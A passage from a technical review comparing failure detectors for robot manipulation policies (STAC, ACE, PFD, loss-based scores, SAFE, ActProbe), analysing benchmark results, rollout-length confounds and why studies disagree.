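PFD had a higher AUROC than Sampling in all 12 groups, which is good evidence that varying the weights adds information. The evidence that PFD is better than ACE is weaker. Each had the higher AUROC in six groups, and much of PFD's average lead comes from one group with moved objects, where its AUROC was 0.640 and ACE's was 0.428. Without that group, the averages are 0.886 for PFD and 0.880 for ACE.

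Lee and Har also tested a real robot arm trained on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box. With a black cup, it succeeded 30 times and failed 20 times. Random network distillation had the highest balanced accuracy at 0.908, followed by PFD at 0.825 and Sampling at 0.800. Detecting one more failure would account for the difference between PFD and Sampling.

PFD needs no training, but it does require choosing σ, and the best value varies widely. In simulation, the best value for π0.5 was 0.6. On the real arm, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the value for the real arm using ten recorded failures, which most of the other methods don't need.

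Each copy also has to process the observation again, because the changes are in the part of the model that reads the images and the instruction. With ordinary sampling, the model processes the observation once for all samples. One changed copy is nearly enough, though, since the average AUROC was 0.852 with just the original and one copy.

### Using the training loss as a score

Lee, Kang and Kuo avoid a second model altogether. Their score is almost the same as the denoising loss that Agia and colleagues used as a baseline. For a network that predicts the noise, it is

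$$s = \mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k)\rVert^2\right]$$

where A^k is the policy's own chunk with noise ε mixed back in at level k. This is the loss that training minimizes. Training has made it small for the demonstrated combinations of observation and action, and nothing has made it small elsewhere. (Their own network predicts a mixture of the noise and the chunk, but the principle is the same.)

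The monitor is used in interactive learning, where a robot hands control to an expert when its policy is uncertain and then trains on what the expert did. The monitor averages the loss over 512 random combinations of noise and noise level, and calls the expert if the average exceeds a high percentile of the losses on the training data. In most tasks, the average must exceed this threshold at two steps in a row.

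The tests used simulated tasks, policies that succeeded about half the time, and 100 rollouts per task. For stacking and the two versions of pushing, the loss score's balanced accuracy averages 0.82, against 0.57 for the ensemble of five policies. The results for the fourth task, plugging in a charger, are harder to interpret because the figures reported for the ensemble are inconsistent. Its plain accuracy is given as 0.37, but accuracy must lie between the TPR, given as 0.22, and the TNR, given as 0.27. On the pushing task, inference was also 3.8 times faster with the loss score than with the ensemble.

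Agia and colleagues' version, averaged over 256 sampled chunks and ten noise levels, had an accuracy of 0.94 on Close Box. A more elaborate version removes all the added noise and compares the result with the original chunk. It takes far more computation and reached only 0.76.

It is less clear that the loss measures a lack of knowledge. Suppose the network always steers towards the same wrong chunk. When the monitor adds noise to that chunk, the network removes it perfectly, and the loss is 0. But at a fork, a very noisy chunk could have come from either route, so even an ideal network makes errors. The score can therefore miss a confident mistake, and it includes some ordinary sampling spread, which may explain why the loss did worse in Push-T than in Close Box, where the policy has few modes. In Lee and colleagues' pushing task, the TNR fell from 0.92 with one expert to 0.52 with two,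 though they also used a lower threshold for two.

Later results are mixed. Rao and colleagues tested the loss score on flow-matching policies at a target false alarm rate of 10%. It caught an average of 55% of failures across nine settings, slightly fewer than ACE or STAC, with results ranging from 16% to 86%. In simulation, they averaged the score over 32 combinations of noise and level instead of the original 512, which may have made it noisier.

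### When the models share a mistake

In the last row of the fork table, both models go left every time, so every kind of entropy is zero, whether going left is correct or leads into a wall. Agreement shows that the training process reliably produces this behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour works.

Models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake. If the plate stood in the same place in every demonstration, "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl at this spot" fit the data equally well. An ideal ensemble would include models that learned each rule, and they would disagree as soon as the plate moved. But networks with the same design and pretraining may all learn the same shortcut. The two VLAs in VFD are especially similar, since they differ only in the order of their fine-tuning data, and PFD's copies are even more alike.

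Rao and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which a policy misread its instruction and turned on the wrong burner while denoising acceleration stayed low. They trace the error to the part of the model that interprets language and images. That part starts out identical in two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

The VFD tests provide little evidence about such cases. The researchers left reworded instructions out of the failure tests because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts, too few successes for a balanced comparison. But in a separate test, VFD rose and the success rate fell as they reworded the instructions more heavily, so the two models do not share every misunderstanding.

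VFD missed 40% of the failures on the real robot and 70% on the drawer task. Shared mistakes could explain some of these, but so could a grasp that slips by a few millimetres or a threshold set too high. Going from two models to four raised balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78, which suggests having too few models was part of the problem. Adding more models of the same kind cannot expose a mistake that all of them make. Models with different pretraining or different demonstrations might expose it, but none of these tests used such models.

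Lee and Har show PFD detecting a failure that looks like a memorized habit. The policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be, and PFD's score crossed its threshold before the failure. However, Sampling separated failures from successes almost as well in that group of rollouts (AUROC 0.943, against 0.961 for PFD), so the policy was probably not very confident there. In the group where both ACE and Sampling fell below chance, PFD's AUROC was only 0.640.

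Disagreement between models can also wrongly suggest that the robot will fail. If two models each settle on a different route round the block, the epistemic part of the entropy is at its maximum for two models, even if both routes work.

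## Why two studies of the same robot runs disagree about STAC

In Push-T, Agia and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC, which tracks how much successive batches of plans differ. Römer and colleagues ran STAC on the rollouts that Agia's group had published and got 71%. The false alarm rates were similar, as STAC flagged less than 5% of successes in the original study and 7% in the reanalysis. But it caught 95% of failures in the original study and only 49% in the reanalysis. The test set contained about 196 failures, so STAC caught roughly 90 fewer in the reanalysis.

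### What changed in the reanalysis

Both groups sampled 256 chunks per replanning step, calibrated on 50 successful rollouts and used a constant threshold. But Agia's group added up every distance since the start of the rollout, while Römer's added up only the last 15. A full Push-T rollout produces 37 distances, so Römer's group never added up more than about two fifths of them at once.

The original study also used a single threshold level, 95%, whereas the reanalysis averaged over ten levels from 90% to 99%. This can explain only part of the gap. If nothing else had changed, the six levels from 90% to 95% would each catch at least as many failures as the original study did, because lower levels are looser. The average detection rate would then be at least 57%, even if the other four levels caught nothing.

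The choice of settings probably matters more. Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 replanning steps and three types of threshold, and for each method kept the combination with the highest timestep-wise accuracy across five tasks. In Push-T, a window of 38 or more steps is the same as a running total, so their search included the original rule. But timestep-wise accuracy gives little credit for catching a failure if the alarm comes late. STAC with the 15-step window scored 0.58 in Push-T. A version that caught 95% of failures and raised no alarm in 95% of successes would score below 0.58 if its average alarm came later than about 78% of the way through the time limit. Tuning for this measure can therefore favour a rule that misses half of the failures over one that catches nearly all of them late.

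Whether that is a fair way to judge STAC depends on its purpose. Agia does not present it as a way to predict failures, but the 2024 paper aims to detect a failure as early as possible and uses STAC for the failures that need a quick response. Römer and colleagues accept that the right balance between speed and accuracy varies. Robots that assist in surgery need early warnings, but in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every false alarm, so a slower and more accurate rule may be better.

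*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports a third result that fits the same pattern. With alarms based on single distances, STAC's balanced accuracy in Push-T was only 0.55, though the study also used a different policy and half as many samples.

### Does an ordinary choice look like a failure?

Römer and colleagues blame STAC's missed failures on tasks that allow several good ways of acting, because the plans sampled just before the robot commits to one way differ a lot from those sampled just after.

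The table uses the MMD and entropy formulas to show how large this effect is in an idealized case, where the tool can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right and the two routes are tight and far apart. It compares STAC's distance with the entropy for one future step, assuming that each route fits inside one of ACE's cells. The values are calculated, not measured in either study.

| What happens | Plans before (left / right) | Plans after (left / right) | STAC's distance | Entropy before | Entropy after |
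|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps to one route | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It commits to one route | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| It stays undecided | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| It mostly changes its mind | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 1.28 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| It changes its mind completely | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the policy commits to one side, STAC's distance rises although the robot is doing well. If the policy stays undecided, the distance stays at 0, apart from small chance differences between the batches. But the robot executes only one chunk from each batch, so an undecided policy has an even chance of switching sides each time it replans. Agia and colleagues use almost the same example to explain erratic behaviour. They say a policy may plan to pass an obstacle on either side but should not jitter between the two. STAC detects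 this jitter only if the whole distribution of plans swings from side to side.

Entropy handles both cases better. It falls to 0 once the policy commits and stays at 1 bit while the policy is undecided. But it cannot detect when the policy switches completely from one plan to another, because the sampled plans all agree with each other both before and after the switch. It is unclear how much the undecided case matters in practice. A few steps to the left usually make the policy more likely to choose the left-hand route, so an even split should last only if the robot's movements barely change the scene.

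The distance of 0.5 for a commitment also depends on the kernel width β, and falls to 0.32 if β equals the squared distance between the routes. The median heuristic, which the original study used for Push-T, usually sets β from both batches pooled together. Just after a commitment, three quarters of the pooled plans are on one side, so most pairs of plans share a route and β shrinks to about the width of that route. Plans on the same route then have a similarity of around 0.4 instead of 1, and the commitment adds only about 0.2 to the distance.

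Commitments alone cannot explain why the studies disagree, because both scored the same rollouts. Commitments combined with the sliding window could. If every rollout contains one commitment, it raises a running total by the same amount in successes and failures. The threshold rises by that amount too, so failures are no harder to detect. With a window, the commitment soon drops out of the total but the threshold stays high, so later failures are harder to detect.

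Suppose that the distance is 0.02 in an ordinary comparison and that each rollout starts with a commitment that gives 0.5. In a successful rollout with 25 comparisons, the highest 15-step total is 0.78 and the final running total is 0.98, and these become the two thresholds. In a failing rollout, the distance rises to 0.05 after the 15th comparison and stays there. The 15-step total then climbs only to 0.75, which is below its threshold, so it never triggers an alarm. The running total passes 0.98 at the 20th comparison. The successful rollout had 25 comparisons, so this alarm does not depend on the failure lasting longer.

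This would produce the few false alarms and many missed failures found in the reanalysis. In the original Push-T results, the forward KL divergence had no clear advantage even though it responds less to commitments, which also suggests that commitments do little to make a running total less reliable.

### STAC and ACE on the same five tasks

Römer and colleagues compared STAC with their own score, ACE, on all their tasks. B is the number of chunks that each score had to work with:

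| Task | B | STAC: TPR / TNR | STAC: balanced accuracy | ACE: TPR / TNR | ACE: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 32 | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Stacking | 32 | 0.35 / 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Push-T | 256 | 0.49 / 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 30 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Push Chair | 256 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.80 |
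| Average | | 0.52 / 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.56 | 0.74 |

ACE was more accurate than STAC on three of the five tasks and raised alarms earlier on all five. On average, its alarms came after a quarter of the maximum rollout length, compared with 42% for STAC. Römer and colleagues point out that STAC caught fewer than half of the failures in Sorting, Stacking and Push-T, where the policy has several good options.

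However, the catch rates exaggerate the difference. Tuning gave STAC a constant threshold and ACE a time-varying one, which is more sensitive. In Push-T, ACE caught twice as many failures as STAC but wrongly flagged 57% of successes, compared with 7% for STAC, and the two had the same balanced accuracy. Unlike STAC's score, ACE's was also a running total on this task because its window was longer.

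Push Chair is the one task where STAC did better. The test had only ten successes, and the gap in the true negative rate amounts to one or two false alarms. But the result is consistent with the idea that STAC does worse when the window cuts off part of the rollout. Chair rollouts last eight replanning steps on average and 22 at most, so a 15-step window usually covers the whole rollout so far.

The number of samples may also matter. STAC had its two best results on the tasks with 256 chunks per step and its three worst on those with about 30. While a policy is split evenly between two routes, chance differences between batches of 32 add about 0.47 to a 15-step total, nearly as much as committing to one route does. With batches of 256, they add 0.06. Calibration corrects for the average effect but not for the fluctuations around it. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible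 explanation.

STAC did slightly worse than chance on Sorting, flagging 9% of failures and 14% of successes. A threshold that is too high would lower both rates but not reverse their order. Stopping some rollouts early may have contributed. When a block fell off the table and missed its box, the researchers stopped the rollout because the policy could no longer succeed, which left few later steps in which the plans could start to conflict.

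Römer and colleagues also compared average scores at single steps, which avoids having to choose how to add them up. ACE distinguished failures in familiar conditions from successes in unfamiliar ones more clearly than STAC did. However, they divided each score by its threshold to put the scores on one scale, and ACE's threshold was sometimes so small that this produced extreme values. The averages are therefore hard to interpret.

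### Does a running total measure inconsistency or only length?

A running total can separate successes from failures even if the score carries no information. In Push-T, a success ends the rollout, while a failure continues to the limit of 38 replanning steps. The average over all rollouts is 31. If that figure covers the test rollouts, successes must have lasted about 18 replanning steps on average. Suppose every comparison gives 0.05, whatever the robot does, and the threshold is 1.6. The monitor then raises no alarm on any success that finishes within 33 replanning steps, and it flags every failure at step 264 of 300.

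Li and colleagues tested a step-counting clock that reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 in Push-T. The catch rate and true negative rate from the original STAC study average to a balanced accuracy of about 0.95. The protocols were not identical, but the original result is not evidence that STAC can beat a clock on this task.

The problem also occurs outside Push-T. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of how VLAs respond to reworded instructions, examined a group of simulated tasks called LIBERO-Spatial. Successful runs took a median of 13 replanning steps, and failed runs took 28. Ranking runs by the number of steps alone put every failure above every success, an AUROC of 1.

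Römer and colleagues compared running totals with windows for several scores, and the totals did much better on tasks where failures last far longer than successes. They therefore concluded that a running total detects failures mainly by their length. Their result shows that summing adds information about length to a score, but it doesn't show that STAC's distances contain no other information.

Their own window does not remove the effect of length either. A Push-T failure with 37 comparisons contains 23 full windows, while a success with 17 comparisons contains only three, and a single window above the threshold is enough for an alarm. If single steps could raise the alarm, a score that spikes at random in 1% of comparisons would flag 31% of rollouts with 37 comparisons and 16% of those with 17. The effect is weaker for windows because neighbouring windows share most of their comparisons.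 Still, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* rejects the highest window average as a score for whole rollouts because of the length effect, along with every other statistic computed over a complete rollout.

### Evidence that length is not the whole explanation

The 2024 experiments offer partial evidence that length doesn't fully explain STAC's results, because Agia and colleagues added up all their baseline scores in the same way as STAC. If length were the full explanation, each of these totals should have caught nearly every failure. In Close Box, STAC caught 99% of failures, but the variance of the sampled actions caught only 26%. Another score, based on the error in removing noise added to the policy's action chunks, caught 37%.

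This shows that a running total does not necessarily track elapsed time well, because a noisy score can hide differences in how long runs last. If failures last one and a half times as long as successes, and the average score varies by a factor of two from one success to the next, the highest totals among the successes will exceed many of the failures' totals. STAC might have done better partly because its distances are steadier, which would make its running total track elapsed time more accurately.

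The timing of STAC's alarms is harder to explain by rollout length. With familiar boxes, two scores based on how unusual the camera image looked flagged every failure and 5% of successes. Such scores should change little from one familiar box to another, so their running totals probably mostly track elapsed time. Their alarms came after 15.7 and 17.9 seconds on average. STAC flagged almost the same share of successes, but its alarms came after 7.2 seconds on average. It must have detected something about how the policy was acting, although the average rests on few cases because only 9% of the rollouts with familiar boxes failed. With unfamiliar boxes, which caused most of the failures, STAC's alarms came after 14.7 seconds, much closer to when a score that only tracked time might raise an alarm.

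Agia and colleagues also plotted the running total against time and found that it grew faster in failures than in successes. If only the length of a run mattered, the totals would grow at the same rate in both. Many failures involved altered objects, so the faster growth could come from unfamiliar scenes. The Close Box results are evidence against that, because STAC left 93% of the successes with unfamiliar boxes unflagged.

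### Tests that would settle the question

The simplest check needs no failure detector. For each published set of rollouts, Li and colleagues calculated the highest balanced accuracy that any clock could reach:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D^{+})$$

Here D⁺ is the largest gap, at any cut-off time, between the share of failures still running and the share of successes still running. If the result is close to 1, even a perfect detector can hardly beat a clock on balanced accuracy, and the test needs a different measure.

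*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* describes a suitable comparison. It uses only the rollouts still running at a chosen step and checks whether those that eventually fail have higher scores than those that eventually succeed. These rollouts have all run for the same number of steps, so elapsed time can predict failure no better than chance. Repeating the comparison at later steps shows whether a score becomes informative as the rollout goes on, which a test on the opening steps alone cannot show.

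This method needs many failures and enough slow successes to compare them with. On the standard LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the study had only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, and none of its length-controlled results were distinguishable from chance. The paper attributes this to the small number of failures rather than a lack of signal. In Push-T, slow successes would be scarce, since a typical success takes about half the time limit.

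Another option is to keep recording after the robot succeeds, so that successful and failed runs last equally long. This control would be imperfect if the robot stood still after a success, because its plans would then probably change little, while a failing robot would have more active time in which its plans could disagree.

To resolve the Push-T dispute, researchers could rerun STAC on the published rollouts and change one setting at a time, first the window and then the threshold level. At each stage, they could compare STAC with a clock among rollouts of equal length. To test the objection about ordinary choices, they could find the steps where the sampled plans narrow from several routes to one and exclude those comparisons from both calibration and testing. If the 15-step version then caught many more failures, committing to a route would be a major cause of the misses.

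## How action scores compare with detectors that read internal features

STAC, ACE and related methods that need less computation all use the actions that a policy proposes. Other detectors use internal features, the numbers that the policy's network computes from the images, the instruction and the robot's state before it outputs an action. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that scores learned from these features detect failures sooner than batches of sampled actions do, and with far less computation. The detectors in *SAFE* also use internal features.

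In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the action chunks a policy already produces are enough for an early warning. They say internal features mix the look of a scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on some tasks does badly on others. Xu and colleagues, who take the other side, offer some support for this criticism, since they noticed that their own learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

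Most published rankings put feature detectors above action scores. But many of those detectors learned from recorded failures, while STAC and ACE use none, so the rankings reflect both the quality of the signal and the benefit of having examples of failure.

### Which detectors need labelled failures

Xu and colleagues use only successful data. Their main score is logpZO, the novelty score that served as a baseline in the VFD tests. They train a flow-matching network f_θ to turn the features O of familiar observations into random noise. At run time the monitor takes a single large step from the current features towards noise and measures how far from zero it lands:

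$$s = \lVert O + f_\theta(O, 0)\rVert^2$$

They interpret a large value as meaning that the observation is improbable. The training noise is independent of the observation, so an ideal network would output exactly −O here and the score would be 0. In practice, the score works like a reconstruction error, which is small where the network had training data and usually larger elsewhere.

SAFE's detectors need labelled failures. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's features from successful and failed rollouts, labelling every step with the rollout's final outcome. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores.

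Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that most steps of a failed rollout are normal. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when putting it down. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same kind of features and labels, but its training only requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest in a successful one. A second training term pushes scores up after the point where they rise most sharply.

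### How STAC and ACE ranked

Xu and colleagues tested STAC with 256 samples on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg. Each task had a normal version and one in which the camera moved up by 10 centimetres partway through. They compared nine scores on each version using two measures of accuracy, which made 16 comparisons. logpZO came first in nine or ten of them (the paper gives both numbers), STAC in four and random network distillation in two. These results don't suggest that sampled actions are a weak signal, since STAC had the second most wins.

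STAC was slow to detect failures. In the nut task, successes took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and STAC's first alarm in a failed rollout came at step 352. Simply flagging every rollout still running at step 250 would have been faster and would have flagged almost no successes. Much of the delay came from the constant threshold on STAC's running total. With a time-varying threshold, the average alarm came at step 119.

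The new threshold also raised STAC's accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others. The paper reports a weighted accuracy that weights the catch rate by the share of rollouts that succeeded. About 90% succeeded in the nut task, so the figure there mostly reflects the catch rate. Weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76, which means STAC went from catching 31–42% of failures to 73–84%. On two other tasks it fell in at least one version, and the average over all eight settings stayed at 0.43.

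Computing STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO, so the researchers left STAC out of their tests on real robots.

Three later studies compared action scores with SAFE. Park and colleagues ran STAC and ACE with ten samples. Huang and colleagues used STAC-Single, which compares one chunk with the next, because *SAFE* had found that it worked better than the version with repeated sampling. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a detector based on information theory, included STAC as a baseline.

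Where the table gives two values, the first is for tasks whose rollouts were used to train the detectors, and the second is for unseen tasks. A single value covers only tasks used in training. LIBERO-10 is LIBERO's group of ten long tasks, VLABench and RoboCasa are other simulated benchmarks, and GR00T is a policy designed for humanoid robots. The SAFE column shows results for SAFE-MLP, except in the comparisons by Yang and colleagues, who used the better version of SAFE for each test.

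| Source | Policy and test | Samples | Measure | STAC | ACE | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 10 | Balanced accuracy | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Park and colleagues | π0, LIBERO-10 | 10 | Balanced accuracy | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
| Park and colleagues | π0.5, VLABench | 10 | Balanced accuracy | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.64 |
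| Huang and colleagues | π0, LIBERO-10 | 1 | AUROC, first quarter | 0.65 / 0.65 | – | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| Huang and colleagues | GR00T, RoboCasa | 1 | AUROC, first quarter | 0.74 / 0.74 | – | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 1 | AUROC, first quarter | 0.62 / 0.66 | – | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 1 | AUROC, first quarter | 0.78 | – | 0.75 |
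| Yang and colleagues | π0, LIBERO-10 | 32+ | AUROC, equal lengths | 0.44 | – | 0.85 |
| Yang and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 32+ | AUROC, equal lengths | 0.67 | – | 0.95 |
| Yang and colleagues | π0.5, real drawer task | 32+ | AUROC, equal lengths | 0.75 | – | 0.94 |

SAFE scored higher than STAC on familiar tasks in nine of the ten rows, in one case by less than a point. On unseen tasks, it scored higher in four of six.

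### Why these comparisons are uneven

In the tests by Park and colleagues, almost every method that reads internal features had access to failed rollouts, including some that normally don't use them. The novelty scores subtracted an observation's distance from failed rollouts from its distance from successful ones, and logpZO had one network for successes and another for failures. STAC and ACE did not use failures. Even so, the five novelty scores averaged only about 0.55 to 0.66 over the six columns of results, while STAC averaged 0.60 and ACE 0.61. Only detectors that learned a boundary between success and failure clearly benefited from internal features.

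Ten samples is also a small number for computing either action score. When a policy is evenly split between two routes, chance alone adds about 0.1 to each STAC distance, roughly 25 times as much as with 256 samples. ACE estimates its entropy from only ten points spread over a three-dimensional grid.

OpenVLA raises a different problem because it outputs one action at a time, so its successive predictions never overlap. Park and colleagues adapted STAC by comparing the actions sampled at one step with those sampled at the next. These actions are for different moments, so the score rises whenever the movement changes. If the arm travels steadily to a bowl and then stops to close its gripper, the two sets of samples differ completely even though nothing is wrong. This version measures how abruptly the movement changes, not whether the policy keeps to its plan. Oddly, STAC got its best results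 in the study with this version.

SAFE-MLP may gain from the length of failed rollouts. Its score is a running sum that can only grow. To set the threshold, Park and colleagues extended short successes by repeating their final score, so the calibration curves go flat when the successes end, while the sum in a failing rollout keeps climbing. Its alarms were often late, as this would predict. For OpenVLA on unseen tasks, they came after the start of the failure by 27% of the rollout's length on average. (A language model had marked when each failure began, and human raters agreed with it in 91% of judgements.)

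A comparison across studies suggests the same thing. For π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP has a balanced accuracy of 0.80 over whole rollouts, but an AUROC of only 0.59 in the first quarter. SAFE-LSTM, which has no running sum, has a balanced accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.59. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are not strictly comparable, but SAFE-MLP's drop would be expected if it relied heavily on elapsed time.

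### ActProbe

ActProbe puts action scores on an equal footing by training on failures too. It computes two numbers from each new chunk. The first, temporal consistency error (TCE), is the mean squared difference between the old and new plans over the overlap:

$$\text{TCE} = \frac{1}{(H-R)\,D}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left\lVert a^{\text{old}}_{R+i} - a^{\text{new}}_{i}\right\rVert^2$$

D is the number of components in an action. ACC scales and smooths the gap by fixed rules, while with TCE a trained network determines how much disagreement matters. For OpenVLA, TCE becomes the squared change from one action to the next, which has the same weakness as the adapted STAC.

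The second number, action chunk magnitude (ACM), is the overall size of the new chunk:

$$\text{ACM} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{H}\lVert a^{\text{new}}_{i}\rVert^2}$$

Huang and colleagues reason that normal progress consists of small, smooth movements and that oversized corrections often come before a failure. If all 16 actions in a chunk have length 0.5, ACM is 2, and doubling the robot's speed raises it to 4. ACM reflects the size of movements only if the actions represent velocities or displacements. If a policy outputs absolute positions, ACM instead measures how far the arm is from the origin of its coordinate system.

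At every replanning step, a small recurrent network (about 24,000 parameters) receives both numbers and the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed. Its output stage combines the network's memory with the current inputs, so it can respond to both gradual drift and sudden jumps. A separate language model encodes the task instruction once, before the rollout, and this encoding sets the network's initial memory. As in SAFE, training labels every step with the rollout's outcome. At run time, the monitor keeps the highest failure probability so far and compares it with a conformal threshold, normally set for a false alarm rate of 15%. Each prediction adds about 3 milliseconds.

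Huang and colleagues tested five combinations of policy and benchmark, with up to 50 rollouts per task. They measured early detection by the AUROC of the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. On unseen tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74 and SAFE-MLP 0.65, a lead of 9.0 percentage points. On familiar tasks, the lead was about one point. STAC-Single, which is not trained on failures, also beat SAFE-MLP on unseen tasks, averaging 0.68 to 0.64 on the three tests where both apply.

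The other main result is an average gain of 12.7% in hypervolume, which combines accuracy and speed. The researchers varied the threshold and plotted each detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, against its average detection time. Hypervolume is the area that the resulting curve covers. A monitor can have a substantial hypervolume without distinguishing failed rollouts from successful ones. For example, if half the rollouts fail, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout has an F1 score of 0.67 and a detection time of zero, so its hypervolume is 0.67.

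### What ActProbe's lead depends on

A detector can also achieve a high early AUROC by tracking elapsed time. Suppose the time limit is 40 chunks. The first quarter of a failure that runs to the limit contains ten chunks, but the first quarter of a success that ends after 20 chunks contains only five. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, so its network could give the failure a higher score just because its first quarter lasts longer. Over whole rollouts, its AUROC is between 0.98 and 0.99 for OpenVLA and GR00T, which is about what elapsed time alone can achieve when failures run to the time limit. None of the published ablations isolates the effect of the time input.

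The instruction also helps ActProbe considerably. In a test on five groups of RoboCasa tasks with GR00T, ActProbe averaged 0.77 with the correct instruction and 0.67 without one. SAFE-MLP averaged 0.66, so most of ActProbe's lead came from knowing the task. Using the instruction is legitimate because a large correction may be normal when opening a drawer but alarming when pouring coffee. However, the network may also use the instruction to learn which tasks fail often, which is not a signal from the actions.

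The real-robot results are weaker than their presentation suggests. The researchers applied the detector they had trained on simulated GR00T rollouts, with the same threshold, to recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe judged 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, SAFE-MLP five and STAC-Single one. On each rollout, either a monitor that always raises an alarm or one that never does would be right, so one of the two would judge at least 12 correctly, more than ActProbe did.

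ActProbe did transfer between policies in simulation, where the version trained on GR00T had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.70 on π0.5, depending on the type of task. When GR00T was trained on a task by trial and error, stopping rollouts that ActProbe predicted would fail let it reach the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. Part of that saving came from restarting immediately after each success, which needs no failure detector. The researchers also retrained ActProbe after every policy update.

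### How much of the gap comes from training on failures

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they also fed STAC's scores into a recurrent network and trained it on labelled failures. These are averages over the three familiar-task tests in the table of rankings:

| Detector | Learns from failures | AUROC, equal lengths | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | 0.62 | 0.61 |
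| STAC with a trained network | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Training closes 20 of the 21 points of the gap in balanced accuracy and 14 of the 29 points in AUROC. The AUROC calculation cuts every rollout to the length of the shortest success, which removes any information from length but also anything that goes wrong later. The paper describes no such cut for balanced accuracy, so some of the 20 points may come from a recurrent network learning to count steps. Training probably still accounts for more than half of the gap.

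ACE gained much less from using a trained network. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.58 and was exactly 0.50, or chance level, on two of the three tests.

Another experiment in *Tri-Info* keeps the training the same and changes only the signal. The paper's own detector uses the last 30 steps to estimate how varied the actions were, how well each action predicted the next, and how closely actions were tied to changes in what the robot observed. It then trains a small network on each estimate. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.881 with the policy's internal features and 0.880 with only the executed actions and the robot's joint readings. With both executed actions and internal features of the scene, it reached 0.897.

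When Yang and colleagues moved the detector to a different policy or robot, it scored 0.865 with internal features and 0.794 with action scores. Huang and colleagues would expect the opposite. But Yang and colleagues first compressed the features with a network that they refitted on unlabelled rollouts from each new setting. When they moved SAFE's detector, which reads raw features, from π0 to π0.5, its score fell to 0.50. Compressing its features in the same way brought the score back up to 0.81.

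The choice of training method matters as much as the choice of signal. In the tests by Park and colleagues, SAFE-LSTM, SAFE-MLP and Hide-and-Seek used the same features and labels but averaged 0.64, 0.78 and 0.84. The 0.20 gap between SAFE-LSTM and Hide-and-Seek is larger than the gap between STAC and SAFE-MLP.

Labelled failures seem to help less on unseen tasks. Huang and colleagues ran FIPER, which learns only from successes, on the short RoboCasa tasks with π0.5. Its early AUROC was 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unseen ones. SAFE-MLP, which also learns from labelled failures, scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unseen ones, so its lead of 0.07 disappeared on unseen tasks. FIPER uses the policy's features for its novelty score, so this result is stronger evidence that a detector can work without failure labels than that it can work from actions alone.

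The best-supported reading is that training on failures explains between half and nearly all of SAFE's lead over STAC on familiar tasks, and that internal features explain most of the rest. Results conflict for new tasks, and the conflict depends partly on whether a detector can benefit from elapsed time. Where training helps, a few dozen failures can be enough. Park and colleagues trained on 210 rollouts for each simulated benchmark, and at π0's success rate of 84%, about 33 of those would have failed.

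## Which failures the scores catch and which they miss

Training a detector on recorded failures helps only if those failures differ from successes in something the detector measures. STAC, ACE and the other disagreement scores measure only the actions a policy proposes. If a failed rollout and a successful one produce the same action distributions at every replanning step, their scores also have the same distribution, so any threshold triggers an alarm equally often in both. Drawing more samples or using a better distance doesn't change this.

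Usually this applies to only some failures. If a share u of the failures gives the same scores as successes, a monitor with a false alarm rate of δ can catch at most

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - u(1-\delta)$$

For example, if 40% of failures are like this and the monitor flags 5% of successes, it can catch at most 62% of all failures.

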